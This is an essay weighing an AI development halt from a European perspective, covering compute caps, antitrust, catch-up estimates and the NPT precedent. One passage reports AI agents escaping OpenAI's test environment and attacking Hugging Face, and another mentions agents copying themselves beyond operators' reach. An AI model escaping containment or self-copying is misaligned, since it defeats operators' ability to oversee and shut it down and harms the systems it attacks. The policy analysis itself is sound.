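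The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. As a rough estimate of the burden, if a law forced Mistral to buy the same service, Mistral would spend about 6 percent of its latest €3 billion in funding on it every year. A smaller company with fewer models should need less inspection, but probably not proportionally less, because someone still has to understand the whole training process. That supports Black Forest Labs' concern about where regulators draw the line. A threshold that exempts newcomers protects them, but it would protect the incumbents if newcomers crossed it as soon as they became competitive.

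David Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the company that is winning it design the rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that the comparison with bank supervisors fails because a private evaluator cannot punish Anthropic as governments can punish a bank. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the organisation Amodei suggests, receives money from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's founders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

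These are reasons to leave supervision to public authorities, as MIRI's draft and ControlAI's plan both do. Capture would still be a risk, since American companies could lobby Washington over where to set the limit, but Anthropic would no longer choose its own supervisors.

### The waiver from competition law

Kersting also objects to Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which PYMNTS describes as narrow. The waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Competition normally forces companies to improve their products or lower their prices. Companies that are allowed to agree on how fast to improve no longer face the pressure to improve, and their meetings also make it easier to avoid competing on price.

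Frontier AI companies may not need an antitrust waiver for most safety work. Miller argues that they have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests, because several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection. Holland & Knight are more cautious and say that laws such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offer only partial protection. On either view, the waiver matters most for an agreement to slow down, which is also the form of cooperation that looks most like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse".

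*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers may well lose, because public support for the same idea does not amount to an agreement, but the case shows why the companies want legal protection.

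Even if the United States granted a waiver, the European Commission could examine a pacing agreement between American companies that sell in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition in the EU, including those that limit "technical development", but it allows exceptions for agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers.

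The objection is much weaker against a halt. If governments set the limit by law or treaty, the companies do not need an agreement among themselves or a waiver. Kersting's criticism applies to Amodei's second step, and Europeans who use it to reject an international ban would need a different argument.

### Amodei's reasons, and why his motive does not settle the question

Amodei expected this accusation, and writes in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has already brought charges of hype and regulatory capture. He says he changed his mind because extra time has become useful. In 2023, he says, models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour directly. He believes one or two more years of this work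 could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

There are also grounds for suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic is winning commercially and has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. Karpf remarks that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the listing. Abbou suspects a simpler motive, which is that the companies lack the computing power to keep up their present speed while new data centres are rapidly becoming more expensive. They would then lose little from a slowdown, since they could use the chips to serve paying customers. Abbou gives no figures, but the idea is plausible.

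Even if the critics are right about all of this, agents still escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Il Foglio*, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face have each given an account of the incident. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's market position. The newspaper's better objections concern the evidence and do not depend on Amodei's financial interests. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast of a far worse attack.

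Judging claims by motive would count against Mensch as well as Amodei. Mensch has as much to gain from a race as Amodei has from a slowdown, and perhaps more, because Mistral needs time and investors to catch up. His argument should also be judged on its merits. He says that AI is still software running on physical machines that operators can disconnect, and that the incidents came from poor design and supervision. Disconnecting the machines works only if the operators notice in time and the agents have not copied themselves elsewhere. He may be largely right about the cause of the incidents, but careless developers are a risk whether or not their systems have aims of their own.

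If negligence is the main problem, the natural remedy is a duty to contain agents and let outsiders check the containment. Governments could impose this duty without slowing anyone's research. Mistral might benefit from such a rule, because it already provides its business customers with systems for monitoring their agents.

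## The argument that a halt would let Europe catch up

The more hopeful European view is that a halt would give Europe time to catch up that it cannot get any other way. For this to work, the leading American developers have to stop, and the agreement has to let those behind them keep advancing until they reach its limit. Europe also needs enough capital, energy and researchers to reach that limit, and being level with the American developers there has to be worth having.

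The full argument is hard to find in print. *AI Preparedness*, a report by the Brussels think tank CFG, comes close in one of its five scenarios. In "Plateau", AI runs into diminishing returns and Europe closes the gap, but technical difficulty causes the slowdown rather than a government ban. Possible pauses appear in a different scenario, "Diplomacy", in which a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk brings governments together. Europe's assets in that scenario are its diplomats and its experience with regulation.

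The people who most want a halt see the prospect of other developers catching up as a danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, and that developer could be European. They conclude that a halt has to bind every country. If Europe caught up and then kept going, they would consider the agreement a failure. They list among the agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", though a draft that leaves the strongest American models on sale would cede that lead slowly, if at all.

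### How long the halt would have to last

In a simple model, Europe's remaining lag at the end of the halt is L − s × D, or zero if that is negative. L is Europe's initial lag in months, D is the length of the halt in months, and s is the pace of European developers during the halt as a share of the frontier's pace before it. The table assumes an initial lag of 15 months, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and that no developer goes beyond the level the leaders had reached when the halt began.

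| Length of the halt | Lag left after a freeze in place | Common ceiling, half the old pace | Common ceiling, the old pace | Common ceiling, 1.5 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 15 months | 9 months | 3 months | none |
| 2 years | 15 months | 3 months | none | none |
| 3 years | 15 months | none | none | none |

Under a freeze, s is zero, so the gap stays the same however long the freeze lasts. Under a common ceiling, Europe catches up only if the halt lasts longer than Europe takes to reach the ceiling, which is 10 months at the fastest pace in the table and 30 months at the slowest.

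The gap could also reopen after the halt. American developers would restart with far more chips and probably with a backlog of ideas they had not been able to try at full scale. If they returned to their old pace and Europe managed half of it, Europe would be 15 months behind again after two and a half years, even if it had drawn level during the halt. Europe would keep its parity after a temporary halt only if it had used the time to build up its computing power.

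The height of the ceiling largely determines which column is realistic. Suppose the leading American model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷, a European lab could legally repeat that run. On the 3,000 chips Mistral used for Large 3, the run would take about 13 years. A large gigafactory could do it in about 145 days, but only after its second phase, around the end of the decade. A two-year halt that began now would end before then, so under a high ceiling Europe would be allowed to catch up but wouldn't have enough chips to do so.

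### Matching a larger model with less compute

A low cap changes the problem. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty whose main provision is a single limit on compute for everyone. If negotiators set such a limit at 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, Mistral's 3,000 chips could complete the largest legal run in 96 days. The cap would take away from American developers a scale of training that Mistral has barely reached. (Medium 3.5 may have used about twice as much.)

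But the American model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations would still exist. If its owner could keep selling it, as under MIRI's draft, a European lab would have to match it with a fiftieth of the compute. It could do that only with better methods and data. If these reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

ln 50 ÷ ln g.

If the factor is 3 a year, as in MIRI's draft, the wait is 3.91 ÷ 1.10, or about 3.6 years. If it is 6 a year, the wait is about 2.2 years.

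The factor of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability. The paper assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. It estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation were built with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is uncertain because k differed a good deal between the three generations. The factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1, at which Europe would never catch up, to 50, at which it would need a year.

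Their figures also indicate roughly how much a cap on training compute would slow everyone down. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, and would still have gained about 0.3 with training compute held constant. A cap that left research alone would therefore cut the pace of progress by a little under half, without stopping anyone.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and its writer admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. It attributes much of the gain to better data, including text written by other AI models.

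Most of these studies try to measure how fast methods improve at the frontier. Europe's task would be easier, because it would only have to repeat with less compute what somebody else had already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI also published on its own site, tracked the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. A critic in the comments thought this range showed that the method was unreliable, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

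One reason followers move faster is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of BERT, an old and simple model, and needed only 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Aguirre's plan would close this shortcut by counting the large model's compute as well.

A cap might also slow the improvement of methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed at that scale by less than a factor of 10. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and it grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the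 saving from that change alone was a factor of about 350. If the best ideas help mainly in large runs, a cap removes part of their benefit, and researchers who can only run small experiments may not recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved overall by a factor of about 2.1 a year up to 2023, and much of that improvement depended on training runs getting larger.

The central estimates imply these waits. The last column applies the formula to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, which would require a 500-fold saving.

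| Yearly saving in compute | Source of the rate | Wait under a cap of 10²⁵ | Wait under a cap of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

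The slowest estimate rests on models with at most 29 million parameters and leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year even though training compute hardly grew, which suggests that a cap would not stop progress. The fastest estimate depends on having larger models to learn from, and that advantage runs out once developers have learned all they can from them. For a cap of 10²⁵, a wait of two to four years seems the most reasonable guess, but one year or six would not be surprising.

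### What a cap would not level

American developers could use the same gains. By the time a European lab matched the old model, OpenAI and Anthropic could train new models of the same size with methods at least as good. If European methods remained a year behind, Europe would still be a year behind overall. The cap would remove only the part of the lag that came from the size of the final training run.

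A limit on training would not remove the whole advantage in compute. In the 96 days that Mistral's 3,000 chips need for one training run at the limit, a company with 100,000 chips can complete 33 such runs and sell the best model. It can also have a finished model use more compute on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models was equivalent to up to a tenfold increase in training compute, though it also makes the models more expensive to run. A limit on training does not restrict the compute used for answers, so it favours whoever owns the most chips. Aguirre's plan at least limits how fast a single system may run.

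Data would become more important. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the collections used to train open models. In 2019, a typical one held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole internet, and developers trained programs to pick out the most useful pages. Europeans can download these collections like anyone else, which helps them. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data they don't share, according to Epoch AI, while Mistral's last funding round raised €3 billion to cover all its work.

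If the halt also banned research into better methods, as MIRI's draft does, European labs could not reach parity this way, because the factor g would be 1 and the wait would never end. They could still benefit from the draft's list of approved methods if the inspectors put the American companies' best methods on it, since every developer could then use them. The companies would presumably fight hard to prevent that, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the risks of their plan.

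### Does Europe have the means?

Europe has little of the computing power and investment that matter most in an open race. It hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 80 percent in the United States, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*. Martens (2024) found in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* that the EU received only 6 percent of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. CFG traces part of the problem to pension funds. European funds hold far less money relative to the size of the economy than American ones, and they put only 0.018 percent of that money into venture capital, compared with 1.9 percent in the United States.

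How much this matters depends on the cap. If costs rise in proportion from MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10²⁴ operations, a run at 10²⁵ would cost $10 million, which Mistral could easily pay. A run at 5 × 10²⁶ would cost $500 million, a large part of its latest funding. These figures exclude experiments, staff and data.

Energy is a smaller obstacle to training than the European debate suggests. *The smart second mover*, by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, puts European energy costs at two to three times those in the United States and counts them among the reasons why Europe is unlikely to catch up. The plans for a medium gigafactory imply about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so 3,000 chips running for 96 days would use about 11 gigawatt-hours, which would cost €1.1 million at an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour. Electricity for the larger run would cost about €55 million in Europe and €18–28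 million in the United States. This disadvantage is small compared with the cost of the chips. Energy prices matter more when a company serves millions of customers every day, and a cap on training would not change that.

The effect of a halt on where researchers work is harder to assess. Mensch insists that Europe has enough researchers, and Martens agrees that the EU is comparatively good at training them, but they tend to end up in the United States. A cap would remove one reason to leave, since researchers in California could not train larger models than those in Paris. American companies could still pay more and offer more chips for experiments, though. Some researchers might also leave the field if a halt made it less exciting or banned the work they wanted to do.

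Law can also be an obstacle, and a halt would not change it. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in September that copyright law effectively made it illegal to develop frontier models in the United Kingdom, according to mitk.am.

Europe therefore has the means to reach a low ceiling, but it could not reach a high one before about 2029. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a halt and a large European AI programme, because a ceiling low enough for Europe to catch up would also leave it with little use for training sites with 100,000 chips.

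### What parity would be worth

In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, Noema editor Nathan Gardels recalls Charles de Gaulle's conviction in the 1960s that France could not be a sovereign power without its own nuclear weapons. He argues that the EU likewise cannot achieve strategic autonomy without significant AI capacity of its own. France never needed as many warheads as the United States, so if the parallel holds, Europe needs enough AI capacity to resist pressure from other countries, but not as much as the United States has.

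Under a halt, a European model as good as the best permitted American ones would still be very valuable, because it would make another access cut like that of June 2026 much less harmful.

The commercial benefit would be smaller. European developers would have to compete on price with American ones that have more chips and cheaper electricity. This outcome would satisfy a government that wants security of supply, but probably not an investor hoping for a European OpenAI.

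### Open-weight models

Many European companies don't need Mistral to catch up, because they build on open-weight models from China and the United States. These models work quite well for a company that needs a cheap, capable model this year. But ITPro reports that Mensch thinks it is a fundamental error to assume that open models made by others will be good enough for Europe.

A low cap on training compute would end much of the supply of new open models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two well-known open models. Developers could train such models under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, but not under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴.

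Negotiators might go further and restrict the release of open models below the cap, because anyone can retrain an open model and inspectors cannot see who is doing it. If the agreement allowed the use of copies already in Europe, as MIRI's draft does, Ecosia could keep using its present models but would not get their successors. If a stricter agreement also banned the use of existing copies, Ecosia might have to return to a more expensive supplier.

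European developers would also be worse off, because open models help them learn. They can take apart a Chinese model, find out how its designers saved compute, and use its output to train their own models. Without new open models, they might progress at half the old pace instead of one and a half times that pace. If they started 15 months behind, they would then need 30 months to catch up instead of 10.

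Mistral and its potential customers have different interests. Restrictions on foreign open models would remove Mistral's cheapest competitors, and Mistral could keep selling access to its own models even if it could no longer publish them. The American leaders would also gain, since their best models are already closed. European companies that run open models themselves would lose, though they most resemble the independent users that digital sovereignty is supposed to produce. CFG recommends the milder course of funding research that makes open models harder to misuse and so reduces the pressure to restrict them.

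A European negotiator who wanted Europe to catch up should care as much about the rules on publication as about the cap, because a high cap with a ban on open release could be worse for Europe than a lower cap that allowed it.

### Reasons for restraint that have nothing to do with catching up

Europe could favour a halt even if it never caught up. The most serious reason is that a loss of control over AI in California would also endanger Europe, and Europeans have little say over the companies that might cause it. Tom Chivers, who helped write "Europe 2031", argues in Semafor's *View* that Europe should take seriously the possibility that leading developers' warnings are right, and still build a safe AI industry of its own. He compares the developers to the physicists who thought a century ago that splitting the atom could produce a terrible weapon, when others dismissed the idea.

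Being behind may even strengthen this reason. A halt is worth it for a country if the harm from a catastrophe that the halt would prevent, multiplied by the probability that continued development causes it, exceeds the benefits the country would give up by halting. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to every country. If the United States would give up 10 units of benefits, it should want a halt once the probability exceeds 10 percent. If Europe would give up only 6, because more of the profits go to American companies, its threshold is 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but Europe's threshold is lower as long as it expects a smaller share of the gains and the same share of the harm.

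Many researchers give probabilities in this region. Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are opinions about something that has never happened. A halt that failed or drove development into secrecy would also prevent less harm than the formula assumes, and CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario could end in an unstable pause with secret development.

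A halt would also give laws and institutions time to adapt. Scher and colleagues expect governments to want at least several years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if the technical safety problems proved easy. European companies could use the time as well. Small ones mostly rely on ready-made AI tools for particular tasks, according to an OECD report cited by mitk.am. A company that reorganises its work around a model can spread the cost over more years if the model is not out of date within months. But it would also miss the benefits of better models, so a halt would most help companies that have barely started using existing ones.

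The third reason concerns where Europe earns its money. Saa-Requejo and his co-author think joining the race to build models would be a costly mistake for Europe, because nobody knows who will profit. The profits could go to hardware makers such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, or to companies that apply AI in particular industries. If they go to the companies that apply AI, a halt that leaves existing models in use would cost Europe comparatively little.

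ASML, Europe's strongest company in the AI supply chain, would lose a good deal of business under a halt, especially one that limited chip production. European technology shares fell by about 2 percent on the first Monday after Amodei's September essay, and ASML, Infineon and Soitec were among the hardest hit, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Investors apparently expected less demand for chips and the machines that make them, although Amodei had proposed only a slowdown. A European government would have to weigh ASML's lost business against the more even competition between AI developers.

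### Who in Europe has asked for limits

Several prominent Europeans want binding limits on AI for safety reasons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its signatories include the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky. Such red lines would forbid particular uses and behaviours, so they might not limit training or change the ranking of developers. A month later, Robinson also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which asks for a ban on developing it.

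The op-ed in Eunews by the citizens' movement Eumans comes closer to linking restraint with Europe's own ambitions. Eumans takes the warnings seriously and credits Amodei with saying something uncomfortable. It objects that his plan lets democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China permits, and that a handful of companies and two governments decide almost everything. It says Europe now has "both a reason and an opportunity to build AI differently". The opportunity it describes does not depend on anyone stopping the Americans while Europe catches up.

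No European government appears to have argued that a halt would help Europe catch up, and the French and German reactions in September suggested the opposite view. Governments may not have considered that a common ceiling would work differently from a freeze. If they have, they would have good reasons not to say so, because arguing that Europe needs a halt to catch up would mean admitting that it expects to lose without one. It would also give Washington, whose declared aim is to stay ahead, a reason to refuse.

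## How Europe answered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

European governments have had to decide once before whether to accept a limit that left others ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and banned all other members from having any. West Germany and Italy resented it for some of the same reasons that Mistral and the French finance minister gave for opposing American calls for a slowdown in 2026, but both countries joined after about eight years of bargaining and hesitation.

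### An unequal bargain

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so by then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those of the five that join promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their civil nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five to accept these inspections.

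The other members get two things in return. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all parties undertake to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for this. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets.

Despite its cut-off date, the NPT was harsher than a freeze in place, because it did not limit how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states could build. A freeze on AI would stop the leaders as well. Each of these states can also block any amendment to the treaty, much as the United States and China could each veto decisions under MIRI's draft agreement.

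### What the Germans and Italians objected to

When Washington and Moscow moved towards a common draft of the treaty around the turn of 1967, a furious debate broke out in West Germany. On 1 March, Thomas Hughes, the head of intelligence at the US State Department, sorted the complaints for his superiors in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Many West Germans believed that the treaty would permanently make their country a second-class power, below Britain and France (Hughes, 1967). The ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, said that the country had put up with the existing inequalities only because it hoped they were temporary. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauß called the treaty a "super Yalta", after the 1945 conference where the wartime Allies had settled Europe's future without the Germans. In a letter to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, he described it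 as "imposed on us" (Strauß, 1967).

Other critics feared that the treaty could hurt industry, because IAEA inspectors from communist countries might spy on West German nuclear technology, or the Soviet Union might obstruct civil projects by claiming that they secretly served a weapons programme. European AI companies could raise the same objection to the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft.

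The third worry was that West Germany would fall behind in civil technology. The nuclear powers could apply discoveries from their weapons work to civil industry, an advantage other countries would lack. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty in principle, told parliament that it must not widen the existing technological gap. He also thought that a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals, could considerably harm the civil nuclear industry of countries without the bomb.

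Hughes thought the deepest resentment was about rank and military power, and about the suspicion that Washington had made a deal with Moscow behind Bonn's back. He did not think the industrial objections were the real ones. His own report offers some support for this. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told a cabinet committee in February that German research would manage without the spin-off. Most of the ministers present were relieved, but opposition to the treaty continued.

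West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, according to an American paper published by the National Security Archive, so in one sense it had little to give up. But opponents of the treaty distinguished a promise to allies from a promise to the Soviet Union, and the country did have the means to make nuclear weapons. In a 1966 estimate, also published by the National Security Archive, US intelligence judged that it could produce enough material for a weapon within two years. By April 1967, Hughes suspected that Bonn now meant to kill the treaty if it could avoid the blame (*Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1967).

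*Italy as a Hedging State?*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti's chapter in Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy* (2017), describes how successive Italian governments had expected to share in American or European nuclear weapons, mainly through NATO, and so to draw level with the other large European countries. The American draft of late 1966 ended this hope by forbidding the transfer of such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including NATO. Italian politicians and diplomats felt betrayed. Over the next two years Italy asked for so many changes that Nuti wonders whether it secretly hoped the treaty would never be finished. Italy also wanted to know exactly which civil technologies the treaty would forbid, in particular joint plants for enriching uranium and nuclear engines for ships.

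### What they obtained

The clearest gain concerned inspections. Six countries, including West Germany, Italy and France, already belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. Euratom legally owned all fissile material for peaceful purposes in its member countries. It also had four facilities that even host-country officials could not inspect without its consent, according to a declassified history of the negotiations released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to inspect, while the United States wanted a role for Euratom.

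On 1 September 1967 the Soviet negotiator offered a compromise. Countries could make their inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", and they would have two years to finish them. Both sides understood that Euratom could negotiate for its members, although the wording does not mention it. Grewe told the NATO allies that the phrase did not cover a supranational body like Euratom. His Italian colleague found the offer discriminatory and would have preferred five years. The phrase and the two-year limit went into the treaty anyway.

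William Foster, the chief American negotiator, had noticed that the timetable let the Euratom countries withhold ratification if the talks with the IAEA "became sticky". West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg withheld it until Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement on 5 April 1973. Nuti writes that critics thought the agreement practically let the Europeans inspect themselves, because the IAEA gained only a right to visit some facilities when the Europeans invited it. The agreement substantially addressed the fear of industrial espionage, and the Europeans got it after the treaty was already in force.

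They also obtained explicit protection for civil industry. Article III requires inspections to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967) describes a US briefing paper listing West German suggestions that Washington had put into the draft. Article V promises countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research costs, but no country has ever used this provision.

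The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide by majority whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. A conference would review it after five years, and a majority could call further reviews at five-year intervals. Bonn and Rome's influence on these terms is less clear than in the case of Euratom, but a limited term did appeal to the Italians. In 1965 Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani suggested that countries without nuclear weapons might renounce them for a specified period if the nuclear powers could not agree on a treaty, according to ACDA (2025), a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. US Embassy Bonn's *FRG Defense Council Meeting on NPT* (1968) reports that Kiesinger was still complaining about the treaty's "inflexibility" in January 1968.

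The time limit proved less useful than the Euratom clause, because the members extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995. A country that disagreed could still withdraw with three months' notice, but only by declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The Europeans got almost nothing enforceable on disarmament. In February 1967 Brandt had named three conditions: a link to general disarmament, no hindrance to civil nuclear energy, and binding interpretations of certain clauses. He largely got what he wanted on civil nuclear energy, but on disarmament he had to settle for the promise of negotiations in Article VI. West Germany stated its own interpretation of the treaty in a declaration and a note when it signed.

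### Why they joined in the end

Few West German leaders were ever convinced of the treaty's merits. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who wrote in 1967 that none of the country's 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported it. Strauß was prepared to end his party's alliance with Kiesinger's if the government signed, and Kiesinger put off the decision. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed on 28 November. He wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and had argued that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on signing. West Germany ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975, according to IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020).

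West Germany also had American protection. The United States kept so many nuclear weapons there that its ambassador, George McGhee, called the country "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". The West Germans did not control these weapons, but they still had a nuclear deterrent after giving up a bomb of their own.

Italy signed in January 1969 and hesitated even longer over ratification. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the treaty's Italian opponents took it as proof that the treaty had failed. Roberto Gaja, the top official in the foreign ministry, proposed a third category of member for countries that could build a bomb quickly but chose not to, but his proposal failed. The United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union all pressed Italy to ratify, 142 Italian physicists publicly called for ratification, and the Canadian prime minister made future nuclear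 cooperation conditional on it. Italy, which needed uranium, ratified on 23 April 1975 and was promised a nearly permanent seat on the IAEA's board.

This makes it hard to say how far the concessions persuaded anyone. Italy might have ratified without them, because its reactors needed foreign fuel. But five governments had made the Euratom agreement their condition for ratifying, and the three smallest ratified within months of getting it.

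### Almelo, and France outside

The treaty allowed European countries to build a large nuclear industry, and they did. Most reactors run on enriched uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that easily sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises this to about 4 percent for a power station. In the mid-1960s the United States supplied nearly all the fuel for Europe's reactors, and Europeans worried that it might not be able to supply enough enriched uranium for the new types of reactor.

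The existing enrichment method, which forces uranium gas through membranes, was enormously expensive. By early 1967 the British, Dutch and West German governments had concluded that centrifuges would be much cheaper. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of them. The three countries agreed to develop the technology together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The company they founded, Urenco, later ran plants in all three.

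The same machines can enrich uranium to about 90 percent, the level needed for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and a kilogram at 90 percent takes about 193 of them if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. A plant has already done about 128 of these, or two-thirds, by the time the uranium reaches 4 percent. The treaty forbade West Germany nuclear weapons but not enrichment technology, so the country legally acquired, under inspection, most of what it would need to make weapons material.

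Italy wanted to be a full partner in Urenco but was offered a stake of 10 percent in one part of the business and 5 percent in another, without a vote on the committee that set policy. It then joined a rival French project, Eurodif, with a stake of 22.5 percent that later rose to 25. Italy also met stiff resistance when it asked Washington for fuel for a nuclear-powered navy supply ship. Nuti recounts that Stefano D'Andrea, an Italian diplomat, warned that such refusals could force Italy to produce its own enriched uranium. France eventually agreed to supply the fuel. Mensch drew a similar lesson from the suspension of Fable 5 in 2026, which also had little to do with any treaty.

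France could be so independent partly because it had stayed out of the NPT. It had tested its first bomb in 1960, so it would have counted as a nuclear-weapon state and could have kept its weapons as a member. When Kiesinger's government sounded out the French in 1967, they answered that each country had to decide for itself. France joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. It could wait that long because it already had the nuclear weapons that the treaty denied to others.

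### How well the comparison fits AI

Researchers on AI governance often use the nuclear comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from such treaties that an agreement needs strong verification, and suggests permanent seats or extra voting power for the countries that lead in AI. Those privileges might keep Washington and Beijing in the agreement, but Grewe could not accept privileges of that kind for Britain and France.

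Several critics reject the comparison. Hatz cites objections from Kaushik and from Klyman and Piliero that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of its development. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive.

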